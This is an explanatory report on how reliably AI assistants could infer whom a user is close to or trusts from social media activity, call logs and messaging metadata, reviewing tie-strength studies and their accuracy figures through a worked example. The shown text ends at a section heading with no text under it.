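# How reliably AI assistants can infer whom a person trusts

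## Closeness, trust and the decisions that depend on them

A personal AI assistant is a program that uses a language model to read its user's messages, calls and contacts and to act on the user's behalf. Many of those actions involve other people, so the assistant needs to estimate the user's relationship with each of them. Researchers have tried since 2009 to estimate relationships from communication records, first with statistical models and more recently with language models.

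Suppose a user named Hanna lives alone and has told her assistant to get help if she ever goes silent for a day, but hasn't said whom to contact. One Saturday she goes silent, and the assistant has to choose from the ten people it can see in her messages and calls. Her manager wrote forty times last week. Her sister calls on Sundays. A former partner exchanged thousands of messages with her until the spring. The neighbour who keeps her spare key writes perhaps twice a year, and an old college friend who now lives abroad writes hardly more often. The other five are two colleagues, a cousin, a running partner and her landlord.

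In this report, social delegation means an assistant making a decision about other people for its user. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the wider term "delegation assistants" for programs that learn a user's preferences, manage information and plan actions over time. Its first example of planning is travel, where a bad plan mostly affects the traveller. In social delegation, somebody else receives the message, the key or the money, and the outcome depends on what that person does next.

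Hanna's case involves alerting, in which the assistant tells a person that something may be wrong. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had a narrow version of this since May 2026, an optional feature called Trusted Contact. OpenAI wants it to connect users struggling with thoughts of suicide to someone they can turn to, NPR reported in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

An assistant may also share its user's location or state of health, which can matter to more than two people. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) showed people messages that an assistant might send automatically and asked whether they would be comfortable with each one as the sender, the person the information was about, or the recipient.

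Granting access is a third kind of social delegation, and covers passwords and bank cards as well as door codes and spare keys. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that work by deceiving an assistant, shows how much private information one program may have access to. Its simulated assistant can look up saved logins, payment passwords, identity documents, bank cards and home addresses, and its replies go straight to whoever sent the message.

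The last kind of decision is whether to believe a request for money or help. Suppose Hanna receives a message in her cousin's name, saying the cousin has lost a wallet and needs a transfer tonight. Hanna's assistant must first determine whether the cousin sent it (the assistant in *Multimodal-SEA* can retrieve reference photos of known contacts to help with this). It must then determine whether Hanna would believe her cousin about money, which even a perfect identity check would not show.

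### Tie strength and closeness

Most of the research that an assistant's designers could draw on measures tie strength, or how strong a relationship is. In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1973) defined it as a combination, "probably linear", of four things: the time two people spend on the relationship, its emotional intensity, its intimacy (mutual confiding) and the services they do for each other. "Linear" means that one could score each of the four, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Granovetter left the weights to later studies and thought it enough for his purpose if readers could roughly agree whether a tie was strong, weak or absent.

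Granovetter wanted to explain how information and influence spread through large networks, and two of his simplifications matter when an assistant has to choose a person. He assumed that ties are positive and that they are symmetric, meaning equally strong in both directions. Hanna's tie to her former partner may be neither positive nor symmetric. Granovetter also counted a neighbour one merely nods to as an absent tie, but he remarked in a footnote that such negligible ties might deserve their own category in a disaster. An assistant looking for help on a Saturday is in a similar situation.

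Peter Marsden and Karen Campbell took up the question that Granovetter had postponed in *Measuring Tie Strength* (1984). They treated strength as something that can only be measured indirectly and imperfectly, and used survey data on friendships to find out which measure tracks it best. Closeness, meaning how emotionally near a person says they feel to the other, was the best measure. Frequency of contact and length of acquaintance both had problems as measures. Kinship and living near each other were only loosely related to strength. Strength also seemed to have two separate aspects, the time people spend on a relationship and its depth. Marsden and Campbell returned to the subject in "Reflections on Conceptualizing and Measuring Tie Strength", an invited piece for the ninetieth anniversary of the journal *Social Forces* (Vanderbilt University, *Professor Campbell publishes in Social Forces*,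 2012).

*No evidence that middleborns feel less close to family*, a survey of 525 people, still describes closeness as the most reliable indicator of tie strength. It asked participants to list everyone they would be upset to lose for ever, then rate how close they felt to each person from 0 to 100. Researchers use ratings like these as the ground truth against which they score predictions.

Examples show why frequency of contact does worse. Lizardo and Jilbert's textbook *Social Networks* (2023) gives the example of a coworker whom one sees every weekday and hates. *Computing and Building Around Tie Strength in Social Media* (Gilbert and Karahalios, 2014) mentions colleagues with whom we correspond "intensely, but not deeply", and childhood friends who still feel close after years out of touch.

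*Ego Network Structure in Online Social Networks* (2022), however, rates contact frequency as the best measurable indicator, especially online, partly because it is easy to obtain from communication logs. It cites a study in which Facebook users named their closest friends in real life, and contact frequency accurately separated those friends from acquaintances. The two findings may be compatible, because Marsden and Campbell's survey asked people to recall only their three closest friends, a limitation that Gilbert and Karahalios point out in *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media* (2009). A count of messages could be good at telling friends from near-strangers but bad at ranking the handful of people who matter most, which is what Hanna's assistant needs to do.

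### What trust adds

Even if the assistant ranked Hanna's contacts correctly by closeness, it would still not know whom she trusts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude one person has towards another, from trustworthiness, which is a property of that other person. Trusting someone means accepting that they could let you down, and relying on them to be both competent and willing to do a particular thing. A close friend may meet only one of these conditions. Hanna's college friend would do anything for her, but cannot open her front door because he or she lives on another continent.

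People don't always trust those they are close to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes lending £100 to a loved one with a terrible record of repaying debts, when you hope they will repay you but don't trust them to. People also trust others they barely know, such as a plumber they have met twice. They can even trust someone untrustworthy, as a successful swindler's victims do.

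There are three things to predict, and they differ in who could supply the right answer. Hanna can say how close she feels to her sister and whether she would rely on her for a loan. She can only guess whether her sister would actually lend her the money, so a model that learned to reproduce Hanna's answers perfectly would also reproduce her misjudgements.

Philosophers disagree about what trustworthiness requires beyond competence and willingness. On what Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, it doesn't matter why the person is willing. Annette Baier held that the motive must be goodwill, and Katherine Hawley that the person must have made a commitment. An assistant that has only logs is largely limited to the risk-assessment view, because it may find some evidence of whether a person has done what they were trusted to do, but much less evidence of why.

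Trust also depends on what someone is being trusted to do. Russell Hardin's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, has three parts: "A trusts B to do X". In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you trust your neighbour to water a plant while you are away, but not to look after your daughter. Similarly, Hanna can trust her neighbour with a spare key, but not with a medical secret if he talks to the whole building. X differs for each kind of social delegation. Someone who gets an alert has to act on it, someone who learns a location has to keep it to themselves, a key-holder has to use the key only for its purpose, and someone who asks for money has to be telling the truth.

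Some philosophers dispute that the three-part form is the basic one. Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without any task in mind, so plain "A trusts B" must come first. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love and friendship, which nobody analyses in terms of a particular task. The majority reply is that general trust grows out of many particular cases. Hawley, for instance, defines it as relying on someone to meet whatever commitments they may have. If Faulkner is right, a single trust score for each contact is at least coherent. It would still be of limited use to an assistant, because each decision the assistant takes concerns a particular X, and Hanna might trust a neighbour in general but still not tell them about a diagnosis.

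In *Coloring in the Links* (2018), Deri, Rappaz and colleagues argue that trust, which they describe as one party's willingness to rely on the other, is among the factors that tie strength alone does not capture. They identified trust as one of eight dimensions of relationships in a review of work in sociology and psychology, and added fun and conflict after 200 online participants described their own relationships in everyday words. They also cite Barry Wellman and Scot Wortley's interviews with 29 people in Toronto, in which equally strong ties provided different kinds of help. Parents often gave money and seldom companionship, and friends did the reverse.

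Surveys can measure closeness and trust separately or combine them in one score. In the questionnaire from *Measuring Social Networks for Medical Research in Lower-Income Settings*, people name the five people they feel closest to, then say which of these they would be most likely to contact in a health emergency, and then how often they have shared activities with each in the past fourteen days. *Social network characteristics associated with mid-to-older aged adults' co-engagement in physical activity* adds three answers into one score from 0 to 7: how close the person feels to the contact, whether they could talk to the contact about sensitive matters, and whether they feel close enough to call on the contact in need. The three answers tend to move together (Cronbach's alpha is 0.81, where 1 is the highest consistency), which supports using closeness as a clue to trust. But a combined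 score hides the contacts an assistant would most need to identify, those the user feels close to but would not call on in need.

### From traces to a decision

Closeness scores computed from social media already exist, as in Gilbert and Karahalios's 2009 study of Facebook. A script turns posts, private messages, comments and photo tags into features, which are numbers that a model can use. Examples are the number of words two people have exchanged, the days since they last wrote, and how often their messages contain words about family, money or health. For phone data, *Measuring social integration and tie strength with smartphone and survey data* lists the frequency of contact, its duration and whether it goes both ways.

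Participants in the Facebook study rated their friends by moving sliders, and the researchers fitted a model to those ratings. The model was mostly a weighted sum of the features, and fitting it meant choosing the weights that brought the sum as close as possible to the ratings. The fitted model can then score a friendship that nobody has rated.

The last step is to act on the score, either by setting a threshold and treating everyone above it alike or by choosing whoever ranks first. Gilbert and Karahalios suggested, for example, letting the friends of a user's strong ties see the user's profile automatically. This would grant access based on a number that began as an answer about how a relationship feels, even though the calculation never included what the user would trust anyone with.

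Language models can work directly from messages, without hand-built features or ratings. *TextOnly* (2025), a smartphone system, gives a language model the user's chat histories and a newly typed line, such as a question about where the electronics market is, and asks for the five most likely recipients in order. The predicted recipient is not necessarily someone Hanna trusts, because whom she probably means to write to depends on habit and topic, and she may write daily to people she would never want at her bedside.

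### Counting the mistakes

Suppose Hanna is in hospital and the assistant must decide whom to tell about her stay and the reason for it. If asked beforehand, she would have named two of her ten contacts: her sister and the college friend. The base rate, the share of all contacts who actually belong to the class, is therefore 20%. The model puts three people above its threshold.

| | Hanna would want them told | Hanna would not |
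|---|---|---|
| Model flags them | sister | manager, former partner |
| Model passes over them | college friend | neighbour, cousin, running partner, landlord, two colleagues |

Accuracy is the share of all ten contacts whom the model classifies correctly. The model is right about the sister and the six in the bottom right, so its accuracy is 70%. Precision is the share of flagged contacts whom the person trusts, here one in three. Recall is the share of trusted contacts whom the model flags, here one in two. The model wrongly flags the manager and the former partner (false trust) and fails to flag the college friend (missed trust). Which error does more harm depends on the decision.

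A program that flagged nobody would be 80% accurate, better than the model, but it would leave Hanna alone in hospital. The rarer trusted contacts are, the higher such a program scores. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), which tests, among other things, whether assistants write only to people the user asked for, avoids rewarding inaction in this way. It pairs every trap, where the assistant should hold back, with a control case that differs in one detail and where the assistant should act, so an assistant that always holds back fails the control cases.

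The base rate also governs precision. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the share of wrong contacts whom the model flags by mistake, which in the table is two out of eight, or 25%. Then

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

With Hanna's numbers, this gives a precision of one third, as before. If she trusted half her contacts with the news, the same r and f would give two thirds, doubling the precision without any improvement in the model. Real contact lists contain a smaller share of such people. The median participant in the 2009 Facebook study had 153 friends. If two of them were the right people to tell, the model would on average find one and wrongly flag about 38 others, a precision of under 3%.

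## Predicting closeness from social media activity

The 2009 Facebook study by Gilbert and Karahalios is a standard reference for estimating closeness from online activity, and *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) still cites it. Its 35 participants, mostly students and staff at the University of Illinois, each spent half an hour in a lab answering five questions about each of a random selection of their Facebook friends, which a script inserted into the friends' profiles. The questions were about the strength of the relationship, borrowing $100, help with finding a job, how upset the participant would be if the friend "unfriended" them, and how much it would matter to bring the friend along to another site. Participants rated an average of 62 friends each, for a total of 2,184 friendships.

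### How the 2009 model works

While participants moved the sliders, the script collected data on the friendship. Gilbert and Karahalios had chosen 74 variables to represent seven dimensions of tie strength, some of which came from Granovetter's definition and others from later sociologists.

| Dimension | Examples of variables |
|---|---|
| Intensity | words exchanged on each other's Walls (pages where friends leave messages that others can read), private messages |
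| Intimacy | days since last contact, photos together, words about family or health |
| Duration | days since first contact |
| Reciprocal services | web links exchanged, applications in common |
| Structural | mutual friends, groups in common |
| Emotional support | words such as "congrats" or "useless", virtual gifts |
| Social distance | differences in education, age and politics |

The model estimates the strength s of a participant's tie to friend i as

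s(i) = α + β·R(i) + γ·D(i) + N(i) + error

R(i) stands for 67 of the individual variables, each with its own weight. D(i) contains products of pairs of variables, so that one variable can change the effect of another. N(i) summarizes how strong the participant's ties are to the friends they share with friend i, using seven statistics such as the mean, minimum and maximum. The model includes N(i) because someone who knows your mother and brother probably matters more to you than someone who knows only your business contacts.

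The term N(i) makes the calculation circular, because the strength of each tie depends on the strengths of other ties, which the model also has to estimate. Gilbert and Karahalios therefore set every strength to zero, fitted the model, put the resulting estimates into N(i) and fitted it again, repeating this until the estimates converged after nine rounds.

For the question about the strength of the relationship, the model had an adjusted R² of 0.534, so it accounted for about 53% of the variation in the ratings after a correction for the number of variables. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1. That error is small partly because the ratings were bunched together, and the errors still spread about two thirds as widely as the ratings themselves (the square root of 1 − 0.534 is 0.68).

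The two largest weights were for days since last contact and days since first contact, mainly because Gilbert and Karahalios gave extreme values to friends who had never communicated on Facebook, so a single message changed the prediction a lot. Intimacy contributed more than any other dimension, 32.8% of the model's predictive capacity, which fits Marsden and Campbell's results. Intensity also contributed a lot, contrary to those results. Gilbert and Karahalios suggest that frequency of contact means more on Facebook because people who keep writing to the same friend have hundreds of others to choose from.

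Unexpectedly, the more private messages two people exchanged in a thread, the weaker their tie tended to be, other things equal. Close friends may need fewer words to understand each other. A large difference in education also lowered the predicted strength, though this may reflect the university sample more than friendship in general.

### What 87.2% accuracy means

The study's best-known result is that the model distinguishes strong ties from weak ones with 87.2% accuracy. Gilbert and Karahalios counted friends rated above the mean rating as strong ties and those rated below it as weak. A prediction was correct if it fell on the same side of the mean as the participant's rating.

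*Predicting Tie Strength in a New Medium* (Gilbert, 2012) gives a baseline of 52% for telling strong ties from weak ones, which implies two groups of nearly equal size. A "strong tie" is then anyone in roughly the closer half of a person's Facebook friends, or about 75 people for the median participant, who had 153 friends. Accuracy at separating these two halves does not carry over to finding the two or three people an assistant might need to identify.

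Gilbert and Karahalios also tested the model on the same friendships they had used to fit it. Researchers usually avoid this through cross-validation, in which they repeatedly hold back part of the data, fit the model to the rest and test it on the part they held back. Gilbert and Karahalios considered this unnecessary because the model was "highly constrained" and they had not tuned the dividing line. They had, however, fitted more than a hundred weights to the ratings. With 2,184 ratings, this may have inflated the measured accuracy only slightly. The 87.2% figure does not show how well the model would work for people other than the 35 participants, particularly those outside a university.

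### The friendships it got wrong

Gilbert and Karahalios then held ten interviews about the friendships with the largest errors, and they quote five of them. The model overestimated closeness in only one of the five, where a participant had accepted a friend request from someone he barely knew from his old high school. He rated the tie 0, and the model predicted 0.44. The two had a few dozen mutual friends, many of them fairly close to the participant, and the model's mutual-friend term raised the acquaintance's score along with those friends' scores.

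Another participant rated a professor 0.85, while the model predicted 0.41. The participant had been a teaching assistant in one of the professor's classes and was pleased that she remembered their name and stopped to chat in the hallway. The difference in education and the one-sided pattern of Wall posts had lowered the prediction. The gap is hard to blame on the model alone, because the participant seems to have compared the professor with other professional contacts. Few people would give a friend 0.85 for remembering their name. Ratings on the same slider can mean different things, and this inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict them.

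The third case was a former boyfriend whom a participant had hardly spoken to in about six years. She rated him 0.6 because they had been best friends for seven years before dating and she hoped to recover some of that friendship. The model predicted 0.11, which may well have described the relationship fairly at the time. An assistant trying to find someone to help her that night would arguably do better to use the model's prediction than her rating.

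The last two cases had more to do with missing data. One participant rated a friend from high school 0.96 and said they trusted each other, but the two seldom used Facebook and kept in touch by phone, email and instant messages. The model predicted 0.47. Another participant was angry with a former neighbour that week but still rated her 0.8. The participant had often babysat the neighbour's child. The neighbour usually wrote to her through the Facebook account of her three-year-old son, so the model attributed almost none of their contact to the neighbour and predicted 0.28.

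An assistant that can read every channel on a phone would probably have found the friend from high school. It might also have worked out who was using the little boy's account from what the messages said. More data would not help with the former boyfriend, and Gilbert and Karahalios doubt that a model should ever try to predict such relationships.

### From Facebook to Twitter

Gilbert tested whether the model would also work on Twitter by building *We Meddle*, a web application that sorted the people a user followed. He kept the Facebook weights almost unchanged and looked for the closest Twitter equivalent of each variable. For example, he replaced words on the Wall with words in public replies, and difference in education with difference in follower count. By the time he wrote the paper, 2,114 people in 52 countries had used *We Meddle*.

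*We Meddle* put people who scored at least half a standard deviation above a user's mean into an "Inner Circle" and those at least that far below it into an "Outer Circle". Users could remove people from either list, and Gilbert counted each removal as an error. The 236 users he studied, who had each made at least one correction and saved at least one list, removed 1,105 of the 14,075 people on their lists, or 7.85%. Users could not add people the model had missed, so Gilbert doubled the figure to 15.7% and called it an upper bound. He concluded that the model largely generalizes because this was close to the 12 to 13% error on Facebook.

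The comparison favors the model more than it appears to. The 236 users followed 27,529 people in all, and nearly half of these fell in the middle and appeared on neither list. A model is most likely to misclassify people in the middle, and the Facebook figure included them. Users may also have left errors uncorrected, so 15.7% isn't strictly an upper bound. On the other hand, Gilbert left out several hundred people who saved a list without correcting anything, and some of them were presumably satisfied with it.

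The errors resembled those on Facebook. The people whom users removed from their Inner Circles disproportionately belonged to large clusters, where one strong tie could raise the scores of everyone connected to it, as happened with the stranger from high school. One user's Inner Circle consisted mostly of former colleagues the user had felt close to before changing jobs. A few annoyed users emailed to ask why their ex-partners were in their Inner Circles. The model could not distinguish an intense friendship from an intense conflict, or a current relationship from one that had recently ended, so it would probably put Hanna's former partner in her Inner Circle.

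But the model could also find people whom a count of messages would miss. One user was amazed that it had placed his girlfriend in the Inner Circle although he never sent tweets to her account. Gilbert estimated that a rule that calls a tie strong once two people have exchanged a certain number of messages would be right at best 61% of the time, against the baseline of 52%.

### Finding the closest friend

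Counting contacts did much better on a different question in *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior* (Jones, Settle and colleagues, 2013). The researchers recruited Facebook users through advertisements and asked them to name their closest friends in real life. For each of 789 people, they took the first friend named and another Facebook friend picked at random. The model had to tell the named friends from the random ones using what the person had done on Facebook in the previous six months.

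On average, people had written 37.5 comments and sent 27.4 private messages to their closest friend, compared with 2.0 comments and 0.6 messages to a random friend. A model using all the variables was right 84% of the time under cross-validation, and adding up eight kinds of interaction was right 82% of the time. Wall posts alone reached 76% and private messages alone 75%, so private communication was no more predictive than public communication. Sharing a school or employer, or being similar in age, added little.

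The gap between 61% and 82% is partly due to the different tasks. Gilbert's rule divided all of a person's contacts into strong and weak, including many near the boundary. Jones and colleagues compared the top of the list with a random draw from the rest, which on Facebook is usually a distant acquaintance. They also warn that their method may be better at identifying someone's closest friend than at ranking friends by closeness.

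Even on this easier task, the full model correctly identified only 582 of the 789 closest friends, a recall of 74%. It wrongly labelled 47 of the 789 random friends (6%) as closest friends. If we assume that people trust their closest friend, the model missed trust much more often than it falsely inferred it in this sample. However, the sample had only one random friend for each closest friend, and a real friend list has far more.

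Jones and colleagues discarded 736 surveys because they could not match the named friend to anyone on the participant's friend list. Some participants had misspelled the name or typed only part of it, but others had named someone with no Facebook account. Jones and colleagues saw no reason to think the missing data were systematic. This is hard to accept for the last group, because Facebook activity cannot reveal a best friend who isn't on Facebook.

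Activity on Facebook may help predict closeness among people who use it because those who communicate a lot through one medium tend to use others more as well, a pattern known as media multiplexity. The friend from high school who phoned and emailed but seldom used Facebook would then be an exception, and an assistant that relied on the pattern would seriously underestimate that friendship.

### Finding a partner from the friendship network

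All of these models depend mainly on what two people send each other. In *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, Backstrom and Kleinberg (2014) instead used only the record of who is friends with whom. They took about 1.3 million Facebook users who had named a spouse or partner in their profile, hid the partner's identity and tried to pick that person out of the user's friends. Each user had between 50 and 2,000 friends, so a random guess would succeed at most 2% of the time.

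The traditional approach, choosing the friend who shares the most mutual friends with the user, found the user's partner in 24.7% of cases. Its weakness is that everybody in an office or college class knows everybody else, so a colleague can share forty mutual friends with the user without being close. A partner may share fewer, but they come from different parts of the user's life, such as family, work and school. Backstrom and Kleinberg therefore measured dispersion, or how poorly two people's mutual friends are connected to one another.

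Write C(u,v) for the set of friends that user u shares with friend v. Then

disp(u,v) = the sum of d(s,t) over all pairs s, t in C(u,v)

The term d(s,t) is 1 if s and t are not friends and have no friend in common within u's network apart from u and v, and 0 otherwise. Normalized dispersion is dispersion divided by the number of mutual friends u and v have.

Suppose Hanna has twelve Facebook friends. Six work in her office and are all friends with one another. The others are her sister, cousin, college friend, running partner, neighbour and landlord. Her sister is friends with the cousin, the college friend, the running partner and the neighbour. The cousin and the college friend are friends with each other, and the landlord is friends with the running partner and the neighbour. There are no other friendships among the twelve.

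Each office colleague shares five mutual friends with Hanna, and her sister shares only four, so counting mutual friends would select a colleague. Dispersion depends on the pairs that one can form from those mutual friends. For her sister there are six:

| Pair of mutual friends | Connection apart from Hanna and her sister | d |
|---|---|---|
| cousin, college friend | friends with each other | 0 |
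| running partner, neighbour | both know the landlord | 0 |
| cousin, running partner | none | 1 |
| cousin, neighbour | none | 1 |
| college friend, running partner | none | 1 |
| college friend, neighbour | none | 1 |

Her sister has a dispersion of 4 and a normalized dispersion of 4 divided by 4, or 1. The five mutual friends she shares with an office colleague form ten pairs, but the two friends in each pair know each other, so both of the colleague's numbers are 0 and the measure selects the sister.

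On the Facebook data, normalized dispersion found the partner 48.0% of the time. A refined version, recursive dispersion, repeats the calculation so that mutual friends who themselves score highly count for more. It reached 50.6%, about twice the hit rate of counting mutual friends. Backstrom and Kleinberg compared it with records of activity and with a machine-learning model that combined 120 features of both kinds:

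| Friend ranked first by | All users | Married | In a relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| mutual friends | 24.7% | 32.1% | 13.2% |
| recursive dispersion | 50.6% | 60.7% | 34.4% |
| photos together | 41.5% | 44.9% | 34.7% |
| visits to the friend's profile | 30.1% | 21.0% | 44.1% |
| all features combined | 70.5% | 71.6% | 68.2% |

These tests use a friend list of realistic length, with one right answer among dozens or hundreds of people, so they are more informative for an assistant than accuracy figures from balanced samples. Here, too, the combined model chose the wrong person in about three cases out of ten. When recursive dispersion ranked someone other than the partner first, that person was often a relative. For married users, the top name was the spouse or a family member more than 75% of the time.

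The network also takes time to reflect a relationship. For unmarried couples who had announced their relationship less than a year earlier, profile visits identified the partner better than dispersion did. The network presumably takes time to reflect a separation too, since people don't usually drop all their mutual friends when they break up, but Backstrom and Kleinberg did not test that. They did find that in relationships up to a year old, users were roughly 50% more likely to be listed as single 60 days later if recursive dispersion had failed to pick out their partner.

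All of the hit rates assume that the user has a partner. Backstrom and Kleinberg also tried to predict whether a user was single, which was much harder. Always guessing the more common answer was right 59.8% of the time, and the network features raised this only to 61.6%. Age, gender, country and time on the site did better, at 67.9%. Single people also have friends or relatives who know people from every part of their lives, and a ranking always puts somebody first, even when the user has no partner. An assistant told to notify a single user's "partner" could therefore get a plausible name.

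### Attempts to repeat the Facebook result

Several teams built new Facebook models after 2009. In *A Feasibility Study for Modelling Tie Strength with the Facebook API*, Pereira (2012) wanted a model that could run live inside an application. Pereira adapted the 2009 model to the data available through the API, the interface that lets outside programs request data from a site, and compared it with a new model fitted to 1,642 friendships rated by 85 people. The new model did slightly better and was easier to implement.

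*Predicting Tie Strength with the Facebook API* (Spiliotopoulos, Pereira and Oakley, 2014) used 18 variables to predict 1,728 ratings from 90 participants. Its model separated strong from weak ties with 65.9% accuracy, more than twenty points below the 2009 figure. It separated very strong ties from all others with 86.3% accuracy, but high accuracy is easy to reach on that task because very strong ties are presumably uncommon.

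*Egocentric online social networks* (Arnaboldi, Guazzini and Passarella, 2013) reported an accuracy of over 80% from just four variables, with recency of contact the most important. In contrast, *Key variables to predict tie strength on social network sites* (Luarn and Chiu, 2015) found that the time variables had no significant effect on rated tie strength among 145 Taiwanese undergraduates. Being together in a check-in (a post that announces where someone is) was among the best predictors. The study's design may explain some of the difference. Luarn and Chiu drew half of the friends from people who had interacted with the participant within the past week, and Facebook gave them Wall posts and active message threads from only the last 90 days, so there was little variation in recency to measure.

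The "over 52 percent accuracy" that Luarn and Chiu report for distinguishing strong from weak ties seems to be their adjusted R² of 0.52, which is almost the same as the 0.534 from 2009. As a classification accuracy, 52 percent would be barely better than chance. They obtained their result after removing 336 friendships with relatives and close friends whom the participant mostly contacted outside Facebook, a group that would include Hanna's sister, because they thought such ties would bias the model.

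*Predicting Friendship Strength in Facebook* (Dhakal, 2017), a master's thesis at Boise State University, describes a model that predicted how 34 students had sorted 680 Facebook friends into close, good, casual and acquaintance. The model chose the right category 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 71% when Dhakal merged the categories into two, close or good against the rest, and to 85% when he compared only close friends with acquaintances. Before running the comparisons, he excluded friends who had no mutual friends with the user and had never reacted to a post, because the model mistook many close and good friends of this kind for acquaintances. Almost every participant failed to recognise at least one of the Facebook friends they were shown.

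These results suggest that Facebook activity can help predict closeness, but that accuracy depends heavily on which friendships researchers include and where they set the cutoff for closeness. The weights vary between studies, so an assistant could not safely apply those from one population to another. Excluding close relationships with little Facebook activity makes prediction easier, but it removes the cases in which a wrong answer would matter most.

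### Less data and weaker ground truth

Access to data influenced this research from the beginning. Gilbert and Karahalios read pages in the participant's own browser, partly to stay within Facebook's terms of service. The studies by Jones and colleagues and by Backstrom and Kleinberg each had a co-author who worked at Facebook. Researchers outside the company had access to less data. By the time Dhakal wrote his thesis, he could get little more than names from Facebook's API, so he asked participants to add him as a friend and copied the other data from their profile pages.

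Some researchers responded by giving up interaction data. Fiumara, Provetti and their co-authors (2012) pointed out that such data are often unavailable for privacy reasons, and proposed a definition of tie strength that doesn't need them. Predictions are also hard to check. *BTS* (2024), a benchmark that compares prediction methods, notes that there is no standard way to establish how strong a tie is and that most platforms don't distinguish between kinds of ties. Some methods call a tie strong if two people follow each other, and others if they interact often enough. A model that predicts these labels well has learned to predict contact, because the labels don't include users' own reports of how close they feel. Hanna's manager, for example, could be labeled her strongest tie because they interact often.

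*ESPRESSO* (Oettershagen and Sarpe, 2026) estimates the strength of ties from the shape of the network alone. It builds on strong triadic closure, the principle that if you have strong ties to two people, those two should know each other. Each tie gets a score between 0 and 1, which is lower when calling the tie strong would create many violations of this principle. Oettershagen and Sarpe caution that the score is not a calibrated probability, so 0.9 doesn't mean that nine out of ten such ties are strong. The principle also favours dense groups over people who connect separate parts of someone's life. In the example with twelve Facebook friends, it would rank Hanna's six office colleagues above her sister.

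## Predicting closeness from call logs and messaging metadata

One of the friendships that the 2009 Facebook model underrated was kept up mostly by phone, email and instant message. Phones keep records of such contact. A call log shows the other person's number, who called whom, when and for how long, and messaging apps store similar details about messages. A program can use this metadata without reading or hearing what people said.

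Nathan Eagle, Alex Pentland and David Lazer followed 94 people at MIT for nine months and compared their phone data with their survey answers. In *Inferring Friendship Network Structure by Using Mobile Phone Data* (2009), they reported that the phone data alone could identify 95% of friendships. Besides logging calls, the phones used Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to detect which other participants were nearby, so the researchers could see who spent time together in person. An ordinary call log doesn't include this information, and most people's friends don't all carry phones set up to collect it.

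### What the features measure

*Show Me Your Phone, I Will Tell You Who Your Friends Are* (Reinhardt, Engelmann and colleagues, 2015) uses 169 features computed from calls, texts, picture messages and emails, though most of the features are variations on a few ideas.

The simplest measure of closeness is volume, which is how many calls or messages two people exchange and how long they talk. Time is limited, so people who spend a lot of it on someone probably value that person, unless their job requires the contact. A person's manager, for example, might rank high by volume only because they work together.

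The regularity of calls may be more informative than their total number. When Kqiku and Reinhardt (2023) sorted contacts into family, friends, colleagues and acquaintances in *Lengthy Early Morning Instant Messages Reveal More Than You Think*, the most useful single feature was the smallest number of calls in any one week. A high minimum means that two people talked every week, whereas a high total can come from one busy fortnight.

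Time of day matters because people keep some hours for those they know well. Kqiku and Reinhardt's ten best features included the share of calls made between 1 and 5 a.m. and the number of instant messages between 5 and 9 a.m. The day of the week can also help. Dwarakanath, Charrier and colleagues (2016) found in *Analyzing the Influence of Instant Messaging on User Relationship Estimation* that a high share of calls on Saturdays was the best sign that a contact was family.

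Who initiates contact may show whether both people want it. Researchers who studied phone records found that ties in which both sides make contact are more likely to last, while lopsided ones tend to dissolve, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Study Links Cell Phone Usage and Relationship Strength*. Ureña-Carrion, Saramäki and Kivelä (2020), in *Going beyond communication intensity for estimating tie strengths in social networks*, measure the imbalance as

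r = | calls made by one of the two people / all calls between them − 1/2 |

The imbalance score is 0 if both people call equally often and 0.5 if one person makes every call. If Hanna's sister always calls on Sundays and Hanna never needs to call first, their tie scores 0.5. Hachen, one of the Notre Dame researchers, says an imbalance can also arise harmlessly because a person with two friends will call each of them more than a person with twenty will.

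Reply times should reflect attention, but there is less evidence that they predict closeness. Dwarakanath and colleagues measured how often participants opened an incoming message within three or ten minutes. Quick opening helped to identify people who shared a hobby with the participant, but it wasn't among the four best signs of a strong tie. People probably answer their managers quickly too, so a fast reply doesn't necessarily indicate closeness.

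### Timing against volume

Ureña-Carrion and colleagues compared timing with volume on a very large scale. They had four months of call records from 2007, covering about 6.5 million customers of a European phone company and 26.4 million ties between them. Nobody had asked these customers how close they felt to each other, so the researchers used a substitute for ratings:

overlap = people whom both are in contact with / people whom at least one of them is in contact with

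Granovetter proposed that strong ties connect people who have the same friends. If a timing feature predicts how many friends two people share better than the number of calls does, it should also be a better sign of a strong tie.

Many timing features predicted overlap better. The best included the number of days with calls, the number of separate bursts of calls, the times at which two people typically talked, and how long they stayed in contact during the four months. Combining several features gave the best predictions.

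Suppose Hanna's sister rings every Sunday for 17 weeks, and her landlord also rings 17 times, but only on the two days when the boiler is broken. The timing of the calls distinguishes the two callers, while the total number does not.

| | Sister | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 17 | 17 |
| Days with a call | 17 | 2 |
| Bursts, counting calls less than an hour apart as one | 17 | 5 |
| Days from first call to last | 112 | 1 |

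The number of calls cannot separate the two, but any of the other rows can. A further measure, burstiness, uses the gaps between calls. If m is the average gap and σ its standard deviation, which is a measure of how much the gaps vary, then

B = (σ − m) / (σ + m)

The sister's gaps are all seven days long, so σ is 0 and B is −1, the lowest possible value. Calls at random times give a B of about 0, and calls that come in clumps between long silences push B closer to 1.

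The study's weak point is that it uses overlap as a substitute for ratings. Like a count of mutual friends, overlap favours office colleagues, so a feature that predicts it well may partly be detecting people from the same workplace. Ureña-Carrion and colleagues also assume that tie strength stays constant over the four months. They expect this to hold for most relationships, but it would not for Hanna and her former partner if the records covered the spring.

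### Close contacts who rarely call

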